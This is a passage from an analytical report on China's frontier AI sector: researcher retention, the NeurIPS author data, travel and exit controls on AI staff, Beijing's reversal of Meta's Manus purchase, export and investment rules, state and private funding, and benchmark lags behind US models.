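If Chinese graduates had been no more likely to work in China in 2025 than in 2022, the second figure would be about 32%. So roughly half of the 13-point gain came from China producing a larger share of the authors, and the rest from a larger share of those graduates working in China.

Few of the 41% who work in China are foreigners. The 39% with a Chinese first degree account for nearly all of that share, which leaves between one and two percentage points for people with first degrees from other countries. Some of those people are Chinese citizens who went abroad at 18 and came back.

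China still loses many more researchers than it gains. The Carnegie Endowment calculates a net loss of 1,729 people for China and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States. These figures compare where everyone in the sample took a first degree with where they worked in 2025, so they include people who left China 20 years ago and are not yearly flows.

**Sampling.** The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, Carnegie used the roughly 10,000 who had entered full career histories on OpenReview, the site that handles submissions. AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results. The sample is large but not random, and authors in one country may fill in their profiles more carefully than those in another. The 2019 round used only 675 people, about 200 of them from China,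 so its 37% could easily be off by six or seven points. The 2022 shares also vary by source. Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% for the United States and 28% for China. These uncertainties are too small to cancel the trend, and Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), who counted all accepted papers in 2024 and 2025, also found that China had become the largest contributor.

A more serious problem is that NeurIPS authorship has become a weaker measure of top talent. The conference accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so its authors are a less exclusive group. American companies have also become more secretive. Google had more of the sampled authors than any other institution in 2022, and Peking University had the most in 2025, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back research that might help competitors. The count misses people who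 build frontier models at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic without publishing, while Chinese companies and universities publish a lot. China probably has a smaller share of the people who can build the best models than of NeurIPS authors.

### How much policy explains

The measures since 2023 cannot explain much of this growth. Most people who published at NeurIPS in 2025 had started university well before 2023, and the first students with AI degrees did not graduate until 2023. The share of Chinese graduates working in China also rose faster between 2019 and 2022 (about 20 percentage points) than between 2022 and 2025 (12 points).

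Older policies deserve more credit. Since the 1990s, the state has paid for Peking, Tsinghua and a small group of other universities to reach world standard, and they trained many of the authors. If half of China's gain since 2022 comes from producing a larger share of the world's researchers, much of the credit should go to decades of spending on higher education and to families who push their children towards mathematics and engineering.

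The growth of Chinese companies is a likely explanation for the other half. Matt Sheehan said in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that five or ten years ago people had to go to the United States for the best AI research, but that by 2025 China offered plenty of it. Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou had stands at NeurIPS that year to recruit Chinese graduates of American universities. Pay has also risen. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, names pay as part of the appeal of companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan notes that Chinese AI and chip firms are giving engineers shares to keep them.

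American policy pushed in the same direction. Since June 2020 the United States has refused visas to postgraduates from Chinese universities it links to the military. Sheehan and Zhuang also describe long visa delays, prosecutions that collapsed, and a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. The pandemic also closed borders, which makes the jump between 2019 and 2022 especially hard to explain. The higher H-1B fees came too late to affect the 2025 figures.

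Carnegie's explanation combines jobs in China with American visa rules, but its data do not show how much each contributed. Comparing universities would help. The 2020 visa ban covers Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, for example, but not most students at Peking University. The share of graduates staying in China should have risen much more at the universities covered by the ban if visas were the main cause, and at all universities if jobs were. Carnegie has the career histories of over 10,000 people and could probably check this.

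Another test would be to compare AI with fields such as chemistry, where Chinese students face similar visa rules but Chinese companies have not boomed in the same way. To measure the effect of pay, researchers would need to survey people who had job offers in both countries. For state grants, they could compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost.

These comparisons assume that people who work in China have chosen to. That assumption will be less reliable in future studies, because Chinese authorities have reportedly begun to restrict some AI researchers' foreign travel. The data would count researchers who are not allowed to leave as having decided to stay.

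## Keeping researchers, companies and models in the country

Senior executives of Chinese state-owned companies often have to hand in their passports, and nuclear scientists and some university researchers need permission to go abroad. Private technology companies were mostly outside this system until recently. Since 2025, officials have gone from advising leading AI researchers at private companies against certain trips to making some of them ask permission for any trip abroad. Beijing has also made Meta give up an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and regulators have discussed keeping the best Chinese models from foreign users.

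### From advice to permission

At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress and that executives would be detained as bargaining chips. Canada had set a precedent in 2018 by arresting Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request, and she could not go home for almost three years.

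The advice against travelling to the United States also covered its allies. Anyone who still travelled had to report the trip in advance and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met, according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. One AI founder had already cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on Beijing's instructions, so the policy began before DeepSeek's R1 made headlines. There was no official ban, according to GZERO Media (2025), and the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province.

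In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the controls at DeepSeek to 2026, so it is unclear when they began. It also reports that by May 2026 other private companies were asking top researchers to hand in their passports. An employer who holds a researcher's passport can prevent a trip abroad without an official order. China's Passport Law forbids unlawfully withholding a passport, so the practice is legally doubtful, but few researchers are likely to sue.

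According to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (26 May 2026), government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before going abroad. Some engineers previously had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need approval. The agencies chose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer, so a junior researcher with rare skills could need approval when a senior manager did not.

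On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the rule now covered some families. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the story, reports that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips. The rule did not ban all travel, and it was unclear whether it covered every listed person's family. Officials planned to add more people over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same story. Someone whose family stays in China has a strong reason to come back from a conference, which is probably the purpose of the rule.

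Most of what outsiders know about the approval system comes from these two Bloomberg stories, which cite unnamed sources. Other articles largely repeat them, and Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the first. The system is plausible because the state already treats executives of state-owned companies in much the same way. Nobody has published how many people are on the list.

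### The exit regulation of July 2026

Between the two Bloomberg stories, the State Council issued a regulation on leaving and entering China. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July, and the government published it on 31 July and brought it into force on 15 September, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Unlike an opinion such as AI Plus, it is legally binding on individuals. Most of its 19 articles concern other matters, such as warnings about dangerous destinations, false visa applications and agencies that help people emigrate. In Article 4, the State Council (2026) gives officials three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving:

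| What the person did | Who decides | Length of the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Broke the law abroad and endangered national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years from the return to China |
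| Broke export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | Not stated |

The clause on technology is the only one without a time limit and the only one under which a possible danger is enough to stop someone from leaving the country. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, points out that the clause gives the decision to the ministry that runs export controls instead of to the border authorities. He sees the clause as a tool for enforcing export controls.

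Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that the clause applies only to someone who has broken a rule, so officials may not use it to stop a person merely because of their occupation or employer. But a person can break the rules without carrying anything across a border. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. The clause might therefore apply to an AI engineer who explained a controlled method to a foreign colleague.

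An authority that imposes an exit ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. It need not do so if this might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Under China's general rules on administrative appeals, a person can ask a State Council department to reconsider its own decision, and then either sue the department or ask the State Council for a final ruling. A researcher who first learns of a ban at the airport and is never told the reasons can make little use of these rights.

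The three grounds apply only to Chinese citizens. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a returnee who has taken American citizenship counts as a foreigner. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese export-control body, notes that an older law lets China stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects or defendants in a criminal case. That could include a case about export controls.

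Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warns that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". He expects that only actual cases will show outsiders how officials use the regulation. By 6 November, Hamamoto had found no reported case under the technology clause and no detailed rules for applying it. Officials can keep a ban secret, so there may have been unreported cases.

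### The approval system rests on something else

The regulation lets officials stop people who have broken a rule from leaving the country. It did not create the approval system that Bloomberg described in May, under which people have to ask before they travel even if they have done nothing wrong. Song and Guan state that the regulation introduces no new system of exit approval, and Article 4 does not mention spouses or children.

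A more likely legal basis is Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013. It lets a State Council department stop any citizen from leaving the country if it judges that their departure may endanger national security or interests. The citizen need not have broken a rule, so the department could apply it to a leading AI researcher and perhaps to a relative. Agencies may also rely on informal pressure, since a founder who needs licences, state customers and computing power can hardly ignore a ministry's request.

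CISTEC reads the new regulation as a clear legal basis for exit bans on national-security grounds, even where nobody has broken export-control rules. This reading is hard to reconcile with the clause on technology, which requires a violation, and the broader power already existed. The State Council added a specific penalty for breaking technology rules and a general duty to give written notice. The notice duty formally gives researchers slightly more protection than before, but officials could probably invoke its national-security exception in most frontier AI cases.

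### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as researching a market or building a website. Its founders developed the first version in China and moved the company to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and investment abroad.

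Officials barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation, according to a Financial Times report cited by Bloomberg. CISTEC dates the reported ban on the chief executive to March, four months before the State Council published its regulation. In April, Beijing ordered the parties to undo the deal. Meta has since begun to separate the two companies' operations and data systems, Newtalk reports.

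Beijing's power over the deal was not obvious, because Manus was by then a Singapore company and its buyer, Meta, was American. Beijing argued that technology developed in China remains subject to Chinese export rules after a company moves abroad. It also had leverage over founders who could not leave China, and perhaps over Meta, which earned about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from advertisers in China. But the order came so late that even if Meta returns the shares and deletes the data, its engineers will remember what they learned from Manus's code and staff.

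How much technology China stood to lose is also debatable. Manus had not trained its own frontier model. One of its founders said in 2025 that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The company's value lay in the software around those models and the people who wrote it. This may be why officials worried about the precedent for other Chinese teams, which could follow the same route with more important technology. Tan reports that by July officials were investigating whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law.

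The Manus affair probably did not cause the travel limits. The advice against trips to the United States came many months before the sale, and Bloomberg's sources said the approval system was not necessarily linked to it. At most, the affair seems to have made officials more willing to enforce and extend controls they had already begun to build.

### Rules on exporting technology and companies

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the commerce ministry added several AI technologies to the restricted part, including recommendation algorithms and voice interfaces. The procedure for restricted technology has three stages:

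1. The company applies to the commerce authorities, who consult science officials and decide within 30 working days.
2. If they agree, the company may begin serious negotiations with the foreign buyer and sign a contract.
3. The company submits the contract and receives a licence, without which the contract does not take effect.

A start-up whose technology is in the catalogue therefore breaks the rules if it agrees a sale before seeking approval. Officials have not said publicly which of Manus's technologies they thought the catalogue covered.

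A second set of controls covers goods, services and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) sets out the licensing system, which has been in force since December 2024. Under the Export Control Law of 2020, a Chinese citizen who gives a controlled item to a foreigner may need a licence even if nothing leaves the country.

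The United States and Japan also control the sharing of technology with foreigners inside their borders. Hamamoto compares the three systems and finds that only China's lets the government stop a person who holds the technology from leaving. Governments outside this comparison restrict such travel too. Taiwan, for example, requires some people who work on state-funded key technologies to get approval before visiting mainland China.

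After the Manus order, the State Council also tightened the rules on investment abroad. According to Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), the new provisions, issued on 1 June and in force from 1 July, are the first administrative regulation to address the subject systematically. Until then, companies had mainly followed rules from the NDRC and other ministries. The provisions also mention staff sent to work abroad, cross-border technical guidance and overseas training, according to Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026). Hamamoto cites a legal commentary that interprets this passage as a ban on using such methods to move prohibited technology out of China.

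The provisions also let the government review overseas investments and transfers of assets that may affect national security. The Jerusalem Post reports that it can order an investor to sell shares or stop investing, and can fine those who refuse. The government did not specify which deals it would forbid, so a founder who wants to move a company to Singapore can't be sure the move is allowed without asking. Tan adds that officials set up a system for reporting suspected evasion of export controls, such as sending technology through a third country.

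In April 2026 the State Council issued two regulations on supply chains. Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group based in Spain, describes them as another expansion of exit bans and reads them as targeting foreign companies that move business out of China, for example by leaving joint ventures or switching to suppliers elsewhere.

### Limiting foreign access to the best models

Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that Chinese regulators had discussed both closed and open-weight models with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. Tan writes that officials also raised the possibility of checking more closely who invests in Chinese AI start-ups. A month earlier, the Trump administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. It later eased the limits on Fable, but Mythos remained available only to selected American organisations. Beijing was reportedly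 worried that someone might use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software.

Closed models are fairly easy to restrict, because they run on the company's own computers and the company can refuse foreign customers. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone can copy it, and regulators cannot recall the copies. To keep such a model from foreigners, the company has to keep it from almost everyone, including Chinese developers who would have built products with it. Regulators could instead ask companies to delay publication, or to release a weaker version and keep the best one for customers in China.

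This would be hard to reconcile with Beijing's support for open-weight models. Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi promoted open source in Shanghai, and China published an action plan for spreading its open models abroad. Tan thinks foreign users of Chinese models may later buy Chinese chips and cloud services. She notes that China's chip exports in June were worth 122% more than a year earlier, and its exports of computing equipment 53% more. But she links those increases to the worldwide boom in AI investment, so they show that the market is large but not that open models helped Chinese companies sell more.

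The two policies can coexist if Beijing distinguishes between good models and the very best. China loses little by giving away a model while American companies have better ones, and it gains users and goodwill. It has more to lose as its models catch up, especially if they can find software flaws as Mythos does, because a foreign army or intelligence service could then use them too. Tan would regard limits on the best models as a logical extension of years of policy.

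The July discussions have not yet led to a published rule, and DeepSeek was still publishing the code for its newest systems in December. Officials also worry about what Chinese companies send to American models. InternetUA cites a September Gizmodo report that the CAC, the internet regulator, was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude.

### What officials hope to protect

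Officials have explained the July regulation only in general terms. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) gives its aims as orderly administration, travellers' rights, and China's "sovereignty, security and development interests". Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) adds that China is opening up further and faces new challenges as a result. Global Times, the Party-owned newspaper, dismissed foreign criticism and said the rules refine existing ones. No published document justifies the approval system, because the government has never publicly acknowledged it.

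The fuller case for keeping researchers in the country has to be pieced together from press reports and the security ministry's general warnings about foreign espionage. Much of the skill in training a large model lies in details that companies do not publish, such as which methods failed and what the next model will do differently. Customs officers cannot inspect a researcher's knowledge of these details the way they can stop a chip. American companies have offered some researchers very high pay, and a single employee who leaves could save a competitor months of work. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) quotes the consultancy Trivium, which took the regulation as a sign of "just how serious China is" about stopping transfers of key technology.

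Travel limits make it hard for a researcher to take a job in California, and they prevent indiscreet conversations at foreign conferences. They do little against hacking, video calls or foreign recruiters in China. They also don't protect what companies have already published, such as DeepSeek's detailed descriptions of its methods. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University told AFP that the regulation would "send a message" about leaks. Deterrence may be much of the purpose, since officials cannot check every trip or conversation.

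The Manus case is the only visible evidence that controls kept anything in China. In that case, Beijing stopped a foreign company from keeping a Chinese-founded team, and founders elsewhere have probably noticed. Officials have not published an example of a secret that a travel limit protected or of a researcher who would otherwise have left.

### Who may stay away

Critics think the controls will cause China to lose some of the people it wants. Bloomberg suggests engineers with international ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying at home and moving abroad. A student who expects to do well might leave before becoming important enough for the list. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* likewise argues that a policy meant to keep specialists in the country could have the opposite effect.

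Returnees face a similar choice. A Chinese researcher at Google who moves to Beijing in 2026 may later need permission to attend a conference or visit friends in California, and their spouse or child may need it too. Most researchers will never be on the list of people who need permission, but those with the best prospects are the most likely to be added. The people the state tries hardest to recruit therefore have the most reason to hesitate about returning.

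Founders can avoid some of the controls by setting up abroad from the start, before they have developed anything in China that Beijing could call an export. China would then lose these companies when they are founded rather than when they are sold. Investors will pay less for a share in a Chinese start-up if Beijing may forbid or reverse a sale to a foreign buyer. US rules have also restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025, so a fall in American funding would not prove that Beijing's controls had caused it.

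Whether the travel limits help or hurt depends largely on how many people they stop from leaving for good and how many they deter from returning, and neither number is known. As an invented example, suppose officials list 2,000 people, 3% of whom would otherwise leave for good each year. The limits then keep at most 60 people a year in China. If 600 researchers a year would otherwise return from abroad and the limits deter one in ten of them, China loses 60 people a year. A small effect on returnees could therefore cancel a large effect on the people already on the list.

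There is some evidence of alarm among the wider public. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a reprint of a report by Canada's Globe and Mail, quotes Beijing residents worried about the regulation. One said colleagues were discussing whether to get new passports before September. An immigration agent described a surge of enquiries about New Zealand, but that country had just made its investor visa easier to get. In September the CAC tried to calm such fears by saying the rules did not target people with legitimate reasons to travel.

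Many people in China associate exit bans with ordinary legal trouble. Safeguard Defenders counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025 and found that use of the bans had risen tenfold over five years. The count does not cover travel limits on AI staff, because government agencies, not courts, impose them.

Nobody has yet published evidence that the limits have changed where AI researchers work. The Carnegie study of NeurIPS authors used data from 2025, before Bloomberg reported the approval system, and the best-known recent returnees, at ByteDance and Tencent, also moved that year. Conference data for 2027 might show the first effects, but fewer departures could mean either that researchers wanted to stay or that officials refused to let them leave. The number of researchers returning from abroad would be a better test, because Beijing cannot force them to come back.

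## Who pays, and how close Chinese models are to the frontier

Companies and private investors have paid for most of China's leading AI models. The state has put more of its money into chips, data centres and technology firms in general. Its contribution is hard to measure because the large sums officials announce may cover ten or twenty years, include industries other than AI, or depend on other investors.

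### Six kinds of state support

| Channel | Size | Who controls it | How firm the figure is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National chip fund, third phase (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | The finance ministry, state banks and other state investors | Committed, payable over about ten years |
| National AI fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | A Shanghai manager, Guozhi Investment, using the chip fund's money | Committed, partly invested |
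| National venture guidance fund (2025) | 100 billion yuan from the central government, with a goal of 1 trillion | The NDRC and the finance ministry | The 100 billion is committed, the rest only announced |
| Loans to small and medium technology firms | 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025 | Mostly state-owned banks | Lent, but to every kind of technology firm |
| Local funds and subsidies | No reliable national total | Provinces and cities | Some announced, some committed, some spent |
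| Stock listings | Varies by company | The securities regulator | Raised, mostly from ordinary investors |

The third phase of the chip fund is about as large as the first two put together. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder, with about 17%, and six state-owned banks together hold a third. When the fund registered in May 2024, the banks said they expected to pay for their shares within ten years. Much of the money may therefore not have arrived yet. The fund does not publish a full account of its investments.

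The AI fund is an offshoot of the chip fund, which pledged nearly all of the AI fund's capital. In July 2026, 东方财富网 reported from company registration records that the AI fund owned about 0.28% of DeepSeek. At the valuation DeepSeek had just received, that stake was worth roughly $150 million, or about 2% of the fund.

A guidance fund puts public money into venture capital funds, whose managers raise the rest from other investors. The government launched the national one in December 2025 and hopes it will attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. It concentrates on start-ups worth less than 500 million yuan and may invest no more than 50 million yuan in any one of them. That could help start a company like Moonshot, but it cannot pay for a frontier model. Moonshot raised about 24 billion yuan in a single round in July 2026.

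Bank lending is much larger. The loan total in the table comes from Paul Triolo, who writes in the DigiChina forum that some big banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. The borrowers also include makers of batteries and medical devices. Bank of China set a target specifically for AI in January 2025, when it promised 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies along the AI supply chain. Loans suit data-centre operators and toolmakers, which can offer equipment as security, better than laboratories that may lose money for years.

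Laboratories need shareholders instead, and the state helps by deciding which companies may sell shares. Chinese regulators slowed new listings in 2023, but in June 2025 they opened a route for unprofitable AI companies to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology firms. The chip designer Moore Threads, which was losing money, got the exchange's approval in under three months that year and raised 8 billion yuan. The model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax raised $619 million, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The state gave these companies priority in listing, and investors supplied most of the money.

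Local support ranges from compute vouchers and cheap electricity to city investment funds. In 2024, Shanghai announced funds worth 100 billion yuan for chips, medicine and AI, but only about 22.5 billion yuan was specifically for AI.

### Five trillion yuan that nobody has

The national figures in the table can't be meaningfully added together. The total, about 5 trillion yuan, counts the AI fund's 60 billion yuan twice, because that money is already in the chip fund, and includes 900 billion yuan that the guidance fund is meant to attract from local governments and private investors. It also combines the loan balance on a single date, which borrowers must repay, with money that the funds will spend over a decade or more. Most of the loans are unrelated to AI.

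The finance ministry's share is easier to trace. It promised about 60 billion yuan to the chip fund, and the central government put 100 billion into the guidance fund. The total is about 160 billion yuan, or 3% of the 5 trillion. State banks and local governments add a good deal more, so total state support is much higher.

The forecast of 4 trillion yuan for computing networks cannot be added to the total either, because some of the companies investing in them will borrow from the same banks.

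### What companies spend

The best common measure of private spending is capital expenditure, meaning what a company pays for long-lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The figures below come from company accounts for the 12 months to September 2025, except where the table gives a calendar year. ByteDance does not publish its accounts, so its figure comes from a Financial Times report.

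| Spender | Capital expenditure ($ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | 120 |
| Microsoft | 103 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 78 |
| Meta | 65 |
| ByteDance | 21 (calendar 2025) |
| Alibaba | 18 |
| Tencent | 13 |
| Chinese government, AI only | Up to 56 (forecast for calendar 2025) |

The four American companies spent about $366 billion, roughly seven times the $52 billion or so spent by the three Chinese ones. Luong cites similar Bloomberg Intelligence estimates for 2025, of at least $350 billion for the same four American companies and less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. That comparison leaves out ByteDance, probably the biggest Chinese spender.

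The government figure comes from a June 2025 Bank of America forecast that China would invest up to $98 billion in AI that year. The South China Morning Post reported that up to $56 billion of this would come from government and $24 billion from large internet companies. The $24 billion is less than half of what the three companies in the table spent, presumably because the bank tried to count only AI. If the forecast was roughly right, the Chinese state spent about as much on AI as the country's three biggest technology companies spent on everything. Together, the state and those three companies would have spent less than a third as much as the four American companies.

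Company totals include things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They leave out rented computing power, which matters more for Chinese companies. The real gap in 2025 was therefore probably smaller than seven to one.

The spending gap has almost certainly grown since. Bloomberg Intelligence had expected the American companies to spend more than $400 billion in 2026 and Chinese spending to stay flat, but by February 2026 the American companies' plans totalled about $650 billion. ByteDance planned an increase of only about 7%. Chinese companies are limited by how many chips they can buy as well as by money.

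### Three measures of the gap

In late 2026, the best evidence put Chinese companies months rather than years behind the frontier, even though they had much less money and computing power than the leading companies.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis compares models in its Intelligence Index, which averages their scores on a set of tests. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on 23 October, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the index. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

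Moonshot soon lost this position because American companies released better models. By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A ranking taken in October would have suggested that China had nearly caught up, but by December it would have seemed to be falling behind.

The other common method measures the gap in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a second Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparing models over several years. The lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model to when the developer published the open-weight model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level.

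The lag was 93 days on 3 December, because it grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. By then Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The original lag falls to 52 days if counted from when customers could first use Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 days before Moonshot published the weights.

Raschka's figures for earlier models do not show the gap narrowing steadily. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model from 2024, was only 71 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate by Mozilla.

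Both indices depend on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests for models of different ages, because each test reflects the period when it was designed. Once most models get nearly everything right on an old test, it can no longer separate them. The paper also argues that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. By that standard, Chinese models improved more between 2025 and 2026 than the lag in days suggests.

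A general index can also hide a large weakness in one field. In July 2026, British and American government testing bodies examined Kimi K3's ability to attack computer systems. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. On general tests, it was about three months behind.

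Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three "cyber ranges", practice networks in which a model must carry out a long attack. Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, although neither completed the hardest range. In July, the British institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on such tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and it thinks the July estimate has broadly held.

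| Method | Result in late 2026 | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Index | 3 points behind the leader in October, 11 to 12 in December | How long it would take to close the gap |
| Time lag on general tests | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on 3 December | Models that companies have not released, and closed Chinese models |
| Time lag on hacking tasks | Roughly four to seven months | Every other ability |

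Studies of open-weight models leave out Alibaba's Qwen4-Max because Alibaba did not publish its weights. Alibaba launched the model in mid-November 2026 and said that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Bloomberg reported. If Alibaba's claim is right, China is closer to the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest. But a developer's claim about its own model is weak evidence, because the developer can choose which tests to publish and which rivals to include.

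Unreleased American models probably matter more. American laboratories may use a new model internally for months before they sell it, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese laboratories can hold models back too, but American ones have far more computing power to train models that they keep for their own research. Two to seven months is therefore a fair estimate of the lag between released models, but it is probably too low if unreleased models are counted.

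### Where DeepSeek's and Moonshot's money came from

Private money, rather than the state, paid for DeepSeek's rise. Founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, covered all of its costs until 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). The fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s by 2022, before Washington restricted them and before ChatGPT made language models popular. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in its first outside round in June 2026, of which Liang was to contribute 20 billion. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside backers.

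State-owned companies invested in DeepSeek later, in its second funding round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the participants using company registration records. The new investors together bought 17.3% of DeepSeek, a stake worth about 106 billion yuan at the company's valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. The state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile and an arm of the state-controlled broker Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of that amount, or roughly 8 billion yuan. China Telecom also invested.

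The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes the investors as a mixture of technology companies and powerful state-backed institutions. The investments by China Mobile and Citic give them a combined stake of less than 3% in DeepSeek. These investments may give the state some influence over DeepSeek's future, but they came more than 20 months after the release of R1.

Moonshot's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture capital firm IDG. *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (李, 2026) reports that the company raised $500 million in late 2025 and planned to spend much of it on more AI chips to train its K3 model. Investors valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion in December 2025 and $30 billion in June 2026. The valuation was US$35 billion in July, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title uses Singapore dollars. The article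 also reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips.

Zhipu is the main exception among the leading developers. It grew out of Tsinghua University, and in March 2025 it took money from investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. State capital can therefore help build a strong laboratory. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two Chinese companies that have most surprised American investors, attracted large sums from the state only after they had succeeded, if at all.

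### What the state did contribute

Education is the strongest argument for crediting the state with China's progress in frontier AI. Public universities trained most of DeepSeek's researchers, and no hedge fund could have replaced decades of state spending on those universities. But few of the many countries with good public universities have a frontier laboratory, so education alone does not explain China's progress. China also had large private technology companies with money to invest and customers to serve.

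Cheap electricity and half-empty local data centres probably contributed less to the best models, but public infrastructure should matter more as Chinese companies move from training a few models to serving hundreds of millions of people.

Chinese developers also have a home market without their strongest competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in mainland China, and any foreign company that did would have to comply with China's censorship rules. This protection has not yet made the developers rich. Luong writes that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software and that the government subsidises their use of models. 李 reports that Moonshot's sales were running at just over $200 million a year in April 2026. Three months later it raised 17 times that amount from investors, so its money came mainly from them rather than from sales.

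The state also harmed the industry, for example through its crackdown on technology companies after 2020 and its limits on Nvidia purchases. No one has measured whether the benefits outweigh the harm. The evidence best supports the view that the state did much to create the conditions in which laboratories grew, but little to choose or finance the most successful ones.

### Shared models

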